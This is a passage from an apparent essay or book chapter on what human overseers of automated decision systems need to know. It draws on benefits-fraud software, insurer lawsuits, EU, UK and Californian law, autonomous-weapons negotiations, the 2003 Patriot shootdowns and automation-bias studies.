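The four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. This is sensible in a general theory, since a factory robot and an admissions system need different kinds of supervision. But it does not help an ombudsman decide whether a particular caseworker met the conditions well enough on a particular file.

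Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on these conditions and spread the work across an organisation, dividing it into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring requires people to have the right information, notice the relevant signs in it and interpret them correctly. Intervention requires them to have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible at the time.

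Gaube and colleagues also distinguish at least three layers of oversight. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns over many cases and redesign or retrain the system, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. This division helps deal with faults that no caseworker could be expected to find. If the software began to flag people who had recently changed their surname, each file would look normal, but an analyst reviewing a month of suspensions might notice the pattern in an afternoon. Adding overseers can also diffuse responsibility, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their scheme to a hiring system with two official overseers.

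### Forty-eight files a day

Suppose a proper review takes ten minutes, in which the caseworker opens the payroll records, compares the dates and sometimes telephones the employer. He can review 48 cases in an eight-hour day. If 400 flagged claims arrive that day and he has to clear them all, at least 352 of his approvals, or 88 per cent, cannot follow a proper review, however skilled he is. If he divided his day equally, each file would get 72 seconds and none would be properly reviewed. The agency would need nine caseworkers to review every claim.

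If 3 per cent of flags are wrong, 12 of the 400 claimants do not deserve a suspension. A random sample of 48 files would contain one or two of them. A caseworker who caught every error in those files would still let about ten wrongful suspensions through.

The agency could use software to pick out the 48 most doubtful files, a kind of preselection that Sterz and colleagues list among the things that can help. This may catch many more errors than a random selection would. But the other 352 payments would still stop without anyone reading the files, so an accurate log would show 48 human decisions and 352 automated ones.

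People under this kind of pressure may still try to check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops involved only four groups of three, so they are better evidence of how such work feels than of how many errors people catch.

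### The drone experiment

Giving people fewer options is another way to make their work faster. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how having fewer options affects people's sense of responsibility. They analysed data from 274 people recruited online, who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble such as a low battery, strong wind or trees in its path. A tone sounded, and ten seconds later six actions appeared on the screen, including flying higher and landing immediately. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one, and could also reject them all.

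One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other three groups, a simulated AI system greyed out some actions, leaving four, two or one available. In the first nine videos, only one action would save the drone, and it always remained available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI system and its developer each were on a seven-point scale.

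People with a single action felt less responsible than any other group. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. Their ratings of the developer did not differ significantly from the other groups' ratings, so they did not seem to be shifting the blame to the company. They made better and faster decisions in the first nine videos. Faas and colleagues found no significant differences in felt responsibility or accuracy among people with two, four or six actions.

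*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that people with only one action also felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and that these differences grew during the session. Among people who had a choice, each extra point of felt autonomy on the seven-point scale was associated with accuracy about five percentage points higher. But feeling autonomous may not have caused the higher accuracy, since people who are good at a task probably feel more autonomous doing it.

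Participants given one action made better decisions, but that action was always correct, so they could fail only by rejecting it or running out of time. Their scores therefore reflect the accuracy of the simulated AI, which Faas and colleagues had made perfect. The experiment cannot show how they would have done with a system that was sometimes wrong, which is the usual reason for having an overseer. Participants rejected every action offered in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, and doing so would not have saved the drone.

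The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. Nobody in any group could have prevented the crash in the tenth video, so nobody met the control condition for it. Yet people who had chosen from several useless actions felt more responsible than people who had been given only one. A designer could exploit this by adding options that make no difference, so that the overseer feels answerable for things she cannot affect. Faas and colleagues also worry about such pseudo-choices.

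Faas and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants were not experts, that no real drone was at risk and that they did not ask about the organisation that deployed the system. They conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as they leave a meaningful choice. But accuracy improved only in the group that had no choice left, and the researchers ask whether the law should require a human in such cases.

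### Legal tests in Europe, Britain and California

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the right applies when a decision is made about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal effects or affects the person significantly. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent.

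The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by adding a person who clicks to approve. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a related manoeuvre in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

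The German court that referred the case saw that SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, because it had not decided anything, and that the lender could not explain it, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had produced it. The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023 by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the court relied on the finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

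The ruling is hard to evade by adding a click of human approval, because it depends on how far the score determines the result. A high rate of agreement is harder to interpret. If caseworkers confirm 98 flags in 100, they may be approving blindly, or they may be investigating each claim and finding that the software is usually right. The agency could find out cheaply by using the tracking test again, mixing in files with scores it knows to be wrong and counting how many the caseworkers reject.

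In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation what does and does not qualify. The Act is also more permissive than the EU rule, because it allows organisations to make most solely automated decisions if they inform the person, let her respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention when she asks for it.

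California's privacy regulator completed a more specific test in 2025, for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions about people. Human involvement counts only if the person meets three requirements:

- She knows how to interpret and use the technology's output.
- She reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

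The Californian rules do not cover public agencies, but their test shows what is wrong in the benefits office. The caseworker can probably read a score. He has a "reject" button, so he may have the authority, depending on what happens to people who use it. But he fails the second requirement, because he cannot open the payroll records and could not analyse them in the 72 seconds he has for each file. The test resembles the conditions of Sterz and colleagues in requiring knowledge and causal power, but it does not mention intentions or self-control, so an overseer whose bonus depends on agreeing with the software might still pass. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties about the competence of people who oversee high-risk systems.

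### Two American insurers

Two lawsuits over American health insurance show how these tests might apply to real approvals. Neither lawsuit relies on any of the three laws, so the laws serve here only as a standard for judging the approvals.

The first concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It belonged to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had given staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the algorithm's estimate, and that employees who missed the target risked discipline. The estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota the same month.

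For a patient with an estimate of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, an employee could hardly depart from the algorithm's estimate. If it applied to an average, she could give one patient an extra week only by taking days from others. Either way, she would have had formal authority to disagree but a strong personal reason not to. Gaube and colleagues warn about this kind of incentive, in which productivity targets reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

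UnitedHealth answered that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions but is a guide that helps staff, care providers and families plan a patient's care. It said that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that physicians make the decisions to refuse it. Those refusals were human decisions if the physicians read the records and sometimes overruled the estimate, even if the staff below them were following a number. If the physicians signed whatever reached them, the refusals had in effect been determined earlier by the target. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and of good faith continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

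The second dispute is about speed. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at the insurer Cigna that compared diagnoses with a list of approved tests and treatments. When they did not match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor for refusal. Doctors signed the refusals in batches. According to internal documents ProPublica described, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with the 50,000 hours it would have taken at ten minutes a claim.

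If those figures are right, the doctors plainly fail California's requirement to review and analyse, and their involvement could hardly count as meaningful under the British test. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system uses simple sorting technology and no AI, that it speeds up payment for routine tests, and that patients do not go without care because the review happens after treatment. Using no AI would not help Cigna under Article 22, which covers any automated processing. The argument about timing is stronger, but a patient who has already had the test may still have to pay for it.

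Cigna might have had a stronger defence if it had openly told customers that it would refuse mismatched claims automatically. A published list of approved tests is a fixed rule that patients can dispute. But the patients who sued in California say that their plans promised a medical director's judgement on whether treatment was necessary. If they did, the 1.2-second reviews may have breached the contract, whether or not the list was medically sound. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the patients' case continue.

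## What the person who activates a system must know

Under California's test, a human review counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the system's output. The rule does not specify how much knowledge that takes. A caseworker at a benefits office cannot understand the software as well as the engineers who wrote it, and no sensible law would require him to. But if he knows nothing about it, he can only repeat its result.

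### Four kinds of knowledge

An operator could know, or fail to know, at least four different things about an automated decision:

- *How the system works inside*: how the software turns payroll and address records into a score of 87.
- *How reliably it behaves in given conditions*: how many honest claimants it flags, and whether it flags more of them in months with a public holiday.
- *The facts of the present case*: that this claimant's employer paid her early.
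- *His own duties and powers*: whether he may reject a flag without asking his manager, and whom he should tell if he suspects a fault.

One person rarely has all four. The engineer who understands the score has never seen the claim. The claimant knows the date of her wages but doesn't know that it matters. A caseworker may have a working "reject" button and still not know that he has a choice, because he wrongly believes he must confirm every score above 80.

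Driving suggests what a responsible person needs to know. Most drivers can't explain how anti-lock brakes work, and nobody excuses them for a crash because of that. But a driver does have to know that the car takes longer to stop on a wet road, that there is a child at the kerb, and that she must give way. Somebody has to understand the brakes, but that can be the manufacturer. If the same division holds for AI, a caseworker who uses an AI system can leave its inner workings to the developer, provided he knows how reliable it is, what happened in the case and what he may do about it.

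### What a flag is worth

The examples so far supposed that 3 per cent of flags were wrong. Few fraud systems are likely to be that good, because fraud is usually rare. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of claims are fraudulent, that the software detects 90 per cent of these, and that it raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of honest claims. For every 10,000 claims, the results are:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
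|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged claims are fraudulent, or about 15 per cent. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(fraud | flag) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15.

The false alarms outnumber the correct ones because there are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one. The software would have to raise a false alarm on no more than about one honest claim in 3,600 for only 3 per cent of its flags to be wrong.

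A caseworker who has heard only that the software "catches 90 per cent of fraud" may well read a flag as a 90 per cent chance that the claimant is cheating. Doctors make similar mistakes. *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results* (Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys, 1978) asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely a person with a positive test result was to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, if the test had a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The most common answer was 95 per cent, but the correct answer is about 2 per cent.

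Overall accuracy can mislead the caseworker too. The software is right about 9,495 claims in 10,000, so the agency could truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate, but software that never flagged anybody would be 99 per cent accurate. A score of 87 means an 87 per cent chance of fraud only if somebody has checked that about 87 in every 100 claims with that score are fraudulent.

If the caseworker confirms every flag, 495 honest people lose their payments. With the right figures, he could see that a flagged claim is about 15 times as likely to be fraudulent as an average claim, which is a good reason to open the file but not to stop the payment. Even if he then found something suspicious that is five times as common among fraudulent flagged claims as among honest ones, the chance of fraud would be only 48 per cent.

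These figures also depend on where the agency uses the software. In a district where only one claim in 1,000 is fraudulent, fewer than 2 per cent of the same program's flags would be correct.

### Whether the operator also needs reasons

A caseworker who knows that 15 per cent of flags are correct still does not know whether the flag on a particular claimant is correct. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a person in the loop often needs an explanation of the system's recommendation before she can be responsible for the decision.

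Baum and colleagues give the example of Herbert, a personnel manager who uses software to help choose candidates for a senior post. The software is biased against black women, so it ranks April, a black woman, too low. Herbert reasonably believes the software is unbiased because an accreditation body has approved it, and he rejects her. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he cannot know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues hold that people are responsible for an action under a particular description only if they could have known that the description applied, so they conclude that Herbert is not responsible for the discrimination.

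An explanation could change this. Suppose it lists April's university, her hobbies and her postcode as the main factors. Herbert may recognise the university as a historically black college and the postcode as a mostly black neighbourhood, and check how the software rated similar candidates from elsewhere. He might also miss the pattern if nobody has told him that software can discriminate in this way. Baum and colleagues suggest that somebody else may then be to blame for not preparing him for the job.

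Baum and colleagues also consider what happens when the software's advice conflicts with Herbert's judgment. He has read the applications and put April in his top three because of her grades, languages and experience abroad, which are good but not decisive reasons. The software leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have found that people with exactly those qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he keeps April or drops her. They conclude that unexplained advice adds nothing when it matches Herbert's judgment, and that he cannot use it responsibly when it conflicts.

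The explanation they want should name the few considerations that mattered most to the output, including any the system got wrong, much as a colleague would when asked for her reasons. It does not have to describe the inside of a neural network. In the benefits claimant's case, the line "two wage payments in April, the second on the 30th" would be enough for the caseworker to see the early payday at once.

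The main objection is that people can responsibly use things they cannot explain, provided somebody has tested them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. An artillery officer needs to know how far from the target a shell may land, but not the chemistry of the propellant.

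Testing can also settle some disagreements. Suppose an audit of 1,000 claims finds that the software and the caseworker disagreed on 150, and that the software was right in 100 of those cases and the caseworker in 50. If the caseworker follows the software whenever they disagree, he will be right two times in three, and his choice is not arbitrary. Baum and colleagues concede that track records can sometimes help in this way, but reply that the two records may be equally good and that for some tasks nobody can establish a record. An employer, for example, never finds out how the candidates it rejected would have done.

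The comparison with drugs is good, but it supports less than it seems to. A doctor who prescribes aspirin knows more than its average effect, since trials have also shown who should not take it. If the caseworker had read in his training notes that most flags in months with a public holiday were false, he would have the same kind of knowledge and might not need an explanation. Explanations are most useful for faults that no test has found yet. They also help only someone who has time to read them, and Baum and colleagues accept that self-driving cars may have to do without explanations because a crash happens too fast. They make no such exception for lethal weapons, because they think too much is at stake.

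### When activation is the last human decision

The caseworker has a claim in front of him when he activates the system. A soldier who activates an autonomous weapon, however, may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target, and attacks when they match. The soldier therefore has to decide whether to activate it before some of the relevant facts exist.

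In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of an army that uses a civilian bus to carry troops. This makes the bus a lawful target, but by the time the weapon strikes, the bus is back in civilian service. The ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because a tank is much less likely to become a civilian object before the strike. The restriction would reduce what the soldier activating the weapon needs to know.

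States have discussed such limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has carried out this work. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, addresses the operator's knowledge in several places.

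The draft prohibits states from using these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The people responsible for using a weapon must be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately. To make that possible, states should limit the weapon's types of target, how long and where it operates, and how many attacks it can make on its own. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, including by learning during operation, because the operator's understanding of it could otherwise become outdated after activation.

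The limits on area and duration matter because they determine how much an operator has to foresee. Suppose a weapon that attacks armoured vehicles can search a small patch of desert for 20 minutes. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in that time. If recent surveillance shows no civilian vehicle within 30 kilometres, the operator can be fairly sure that none will reach the patch before the weapon shuts down. If the weapon searches for six hours, a lorry could arrive from 360 kilometres away, and no operator can know what every vehicle within that distance will do.

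The draft also says that states should test the weapons, including in realistic simulations, so that people understand what the weapons can and cannot do. States should train personnel in the "capabilities and limitations of the autonomous functions" in the expected circumstances, provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", and try to prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Operators would not have to understand the programming. However, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, doubts that anybody can reliably test the more complex systems. If it is right, training cannot solve the problem, because the army would have no reliable figures on those systems to teach.

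### From the draft to the text of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after more changes to the draft. Two days later, the Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public. The chair described its contents to a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed a requirement of control and human judgement, measures on responsibility, and a requirement that people *can* understand the use and expected effects of a weapon in different circumstances.

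The word "can" was a late change. The day before adoption, the chair told delegates that it is difficult to ensure that somebody understands a weapon, so the text would instead ensure that they can understand it (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). This requirement is easier to check but weaker. An army could meet it by supplying an excellent manual that none of its operators had read, so much depends on the provisions about training.

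Delegates also argued about how far a weapon's behaviour should be explainable. In an earlier session that week, according to the United Nations transcript, Australia asked for systems that are "adequately" predictable and explainable, meaning enough to inform a human's judgement. Britain wanted their behaviour to be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using them. Both positions resemble Baum and colleagues' argument, although an explanation of a particular strike would usually come too late for the person who activated the weapon.

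On the final day, the chair put on record what counts as choosing a target. Attack planners who pick out a particular formation of vehicles have chosen a specific group of targets, but if they enter a category such as "tanks" and the system finds the tanks itself, the weapon still counts as autonomous. In the same United Nations transcript, Turkey states that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. That reading is plausible, but it makes the operator's knowledge at activation more important, because she may have no later chance to correct a mistake.

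The compromise disappointed several states. Austria complained that a few delegations had removed important paragraphs at the last minute. The ICRC had also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it thought that in almost any realistic battle they would risk attacking civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

### Judgement or control

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the United States delegation rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. American officials argue that the law of war already requires human judgement where it matters, and that no single threshold of control could suit every weapon. A system that shoots down drones around a ship, for example, may need less human input than one that searches for targets in a city. The officials also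 fear that fixed rules would handicap armies whose enemies ignore them, and that a preoccupation with technical control could obscure commanders' responsibility.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, sets American policy on weapons with autonomous functions. These weapons must leave "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the people who command and operate them, and the department must test them realistically and review their legality. An autonomous weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask for further input. In practice, this requirement is close to some of the limits in the GGE's draft, so the disagreement is mainly about whether other countries may hold the United States to a common standard, and less about what an operator should know.

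The choice between "care" and "control" could still affect who gets the blame. A badly trained operator who sincerely believes that a weapon can tell a tractor from a tank is acting in good faith, although "care" might require her to check. However sincere she is, she does not control the weapon's effects, so requiring "control" puts more pressure on the army to find out whether her belief is true.

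The Lieber Institute's article also describes how judgement can fail even when a person approves every target. Operators of Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected militants, reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, with an error rate of about 10 per cent. The Israeli military has disputed such accounts, saying that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the figures are right, the officers had an error rate but the operators had no time to find out which targets were errors, so a lack of reliability data does not explain the failure.

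For now, what an operator must know depends mainly on the general law of war and her own country's policies. The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that delegates chose "develop" because some objected to "negotiate". About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The existing treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision.

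### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down two allied jets. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The system's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had completed their training, but it had focused on recognising generic threats rather than threats specific to Iraq or false alarms.

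The crew knew how to operate the system and knew their duty to defend the unit, but they didn't know how the system behaved in the conditions around them. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriots had faced nine ballistic missiles in the areas they were defending, while coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 missions. The arithmetic is the same as in the benefits office. A system that mistook only one flight in 20,000 for a missile would still do so about twice. The board also found that the army had taught operators to trust the software, which was reasonable preparation for a heavy missile attack but not for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

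The Navy jet case involved a different kind of ignorance. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado was lost, units kept their launchers on standby so that they could not fire automatically. When a track that looked like a missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently to prepare for a possible attack. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired. The officer apparently did not know that her order would be the last human decision before the launch.

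A crew cannot work out a missile system's false-alarm rate in the minute before it fires. The army could have worked out the rate in advance and trained crews for it, so the army seems to bear most of the responsibility for the crews' ignorance.

### What a commander should have known

Under international criminal law, commanders can be responsible for crimes that nobody told them about. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, says military commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective command and control. The commander must have known, or "should have known" in the circumstances, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes. She must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or report them for investigation. The crimes must have resulted from her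 failure to exercise proper control.

The doctrine of command responsibility does not fit autonomous weapons well, because it makes a commander answer for the crimes of people, and a weapon cannot commit a crime. If a soldier deliberately uses an autonomous weapon against civilians and the commander should have foreseen it, the doctrine applies as usual. If the soldier instead misunderstood what the weapon would attack, the soldier has probably committed no war crime, since most war crimes require intent and knowledge. The commander then has no subordinate's crime to answer for. A military court might still punish the soldier or the commander for negligence under national law.

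"Should have known" is more useful as a standard for the commander's own conduct. A colonel who has received two reports that a weapon attacked farm vehicles cannot claim that the third attack surprised her. Nor can she escape the standard by telling her staff to stop sending reports. But a commander can only learn from incidents if somebody records and investigates them, which is presumably why the GGE's draft also called for effective internal procedures for doing so.

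### The duty to train under EU law

The EU's AI Act does not cover military systems, but it regulates what civilian operators must be able to understand. It sets a general duty for all AI systems and stricter duties for those it classes as high-risk. The high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to decide whether people can get or keep essential benefits, so the fraud software would probably count.

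The general duty is in Article 4, which has applied since February 2025. It originally required developers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 softened the requirement. The caseworker may lose little from this change, because he could learn from a general course that AI systems make mistakes without learning that 85 per cent of his flags are wrong.

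More specifically, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capacities and limitations, notice when something is going wrong, and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The article does not require them to be able to explain the system's inner workings.

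Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them in it. The agency could not meet this duty just by passing on the developer's manual. The manual may list a detection rate of 90 per cent for fraud and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent for honest claims, but the developer does not know how common fraud is in the agency's district. The agency has to supply that figure before anyone can tell the caseworker how likely a flagged claim is to be fraudulent.

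These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the same amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list, including benefits software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, Articles 14 and 26 do not bind an agency, though national law or its own rules may still require it to train its staff.

### When ignorance is an excuse

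Suppose the caseworker says he had no idea most flags were false. Like John with the treadmill button, he has a weaker excuse if his ignorance was his own fault. *Culpable Ignorance* (Holly Smith, 1983) discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. The doctor did not know the treatment was dangerous, but would have known if he had read a recent medical journal, as he should have. Smith separates his failure to read the journal from the treatment he later gives in good faith. He is clearly to blame for not reading it, but it is harder to say whether he is also to blame for the baby's injury.

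The benefits office raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. If the caseworker skips his training notes one afternoon and then confirms 495 false flags, he might be to blame only for his laziness or for all 495 suspensions. A colleague who skipped the same notes but moved to another department the next day would have harmed nobody. If the two were equally careless, and blame should depend only on carelessness, then they are equally to blame.

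The philosophers Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman set a much higher bar for blame, arguing that ignorance is culpable only if it goes back to a moment when the person knew she was doing wrong. On this view, a manager who never thought to ask about false alarms may be blameless, because she never knowingly neglected a duty. William FitzPatrick (2008) replies that she is culpable if she could reasonably have been expected to find out and failed to do so because of a fault such as laziness or arrogance. FitzPatrick's view seems more convincing for people in official positions. The head of the fraud unit accepted a job that includes making sure suspensions are sound, and excusing her because she never thought about errors would give the least curious managers the best defence.

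How much the caseworker's ignorance excuses him therefore depends on its cause. If the agency explained the figures clearly, gave him time to use them and retrained him often enough to keep up the skill, he is largely to blame for ignoring them. If the agency never calculated the figures, he has a good excuse but the agency does not, because it could have properly investigated a sample of flagged claims. Making him sign a form saying he "understands the limitations of the system" would not change this.

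The case is harder when a caseworker suspects that many of the flags are wrong, because claimants keep telephoning to dispute their suspensions, but doesn't know the error rate. He cannot calculate it himself, but he can ask for it, report the calls and decline to confirm the files he doubts. He is partly to blame for the next wrongful suspension if he does none of this, but if he asks and his manager tells him to keep confirming, she bears most of the blame.

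## How automation weakens attention and skill

Suppose the benefits agency buys much better software, and only 3 in 100 of its flags are wrong. The agency tells the caseworker the error rate, lets him open the payroll records and gives him ten minutes for each file. After a year he may still be worse at finding the wrong flags than he was in his first week. People who work with automation often accept its output unchecked, lose track of what it is doing, and forget how to do the work themselves. Psychologists had studied these problems in control rooms and cockpits for decades before governments began to require human oversight of AI.

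### What automation leaves for people to do

Engineers often automate an industrial process because they think its operators are slow and make mistakes. But as Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out, they leave the operators whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Her argument about the consequences has three steps:

1. The machine takes over the routine work, and people only monitor it and step in when something goes wrong.
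2. The routine work was also their practice, so their skills fade without it.
3. They step in only when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than the routine work did.

The better the automation is, the less practice people get at stepping in when they are needed. Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might therefore need the largest investment in training.

Bainbridge thought, as Matthias later did, that monitoring can be impossible when a computer decides faster than a person and considers more factors. The operator can then judge only whether the results look acceptable. If a company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why it should be good enough to assess the results.

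This argument is strongest when the person and the computer have the same information. But the caseworker can phone an employer, which the software cannot do, so he may find a mistake even if he is no better than the software at calculating scores.

Bainbridge also knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual control at night unless a manager was present. Automation had left them with a very boring and very responsible job, and they presumably preferred to run the plant themselves.

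### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output despite better evidence, as the caseworker does when he confirms a flag without looking at the pay dates. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, nobody at the agency may ever open a fraudulent claim that the software has not flagged.

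Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said their other instruments were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

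Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They had a low opinion of the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent, but this did not make them check.

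Overall, though, the aid prevented more errors than it caused. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it.

In medicine, too, AI can improve overall accuracy while causing some errors. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to look for torn knee ligaments in 200 MRI cases, with and without AI, in a randomised crossover study. Their accuracy rose from 87.2 per cent without the AI to 96.4 per cent with it. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with the AI, and it affected clinicians at every level of expertise. At these rates, clinicians would make 128 errors in 1,000 diagnoses without the AI and 36 with it, about 16 of them from automation bias.

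*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), an economic model of liability for AI, presents the 45.5 per cent figure as an example of oversight failing in just the way the EU's AI Act anticipates. That is fair, but the percentage alone does not show how many errors the AI prevented.

The effect can be much larger when people have come to trust a system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

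This system was simulated, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep one that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms. But Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine radiologists with commercial software and found that false AI findings made them more suspicious of an aneurysm.

Some people who make errors of commission do check the other evidence first. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes some who noticed contrary evidence but gave it too little weight, and others who looked at it without taking it in. Bainbridge had seen something similar in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention. But the operators could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

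### Losing track while watching

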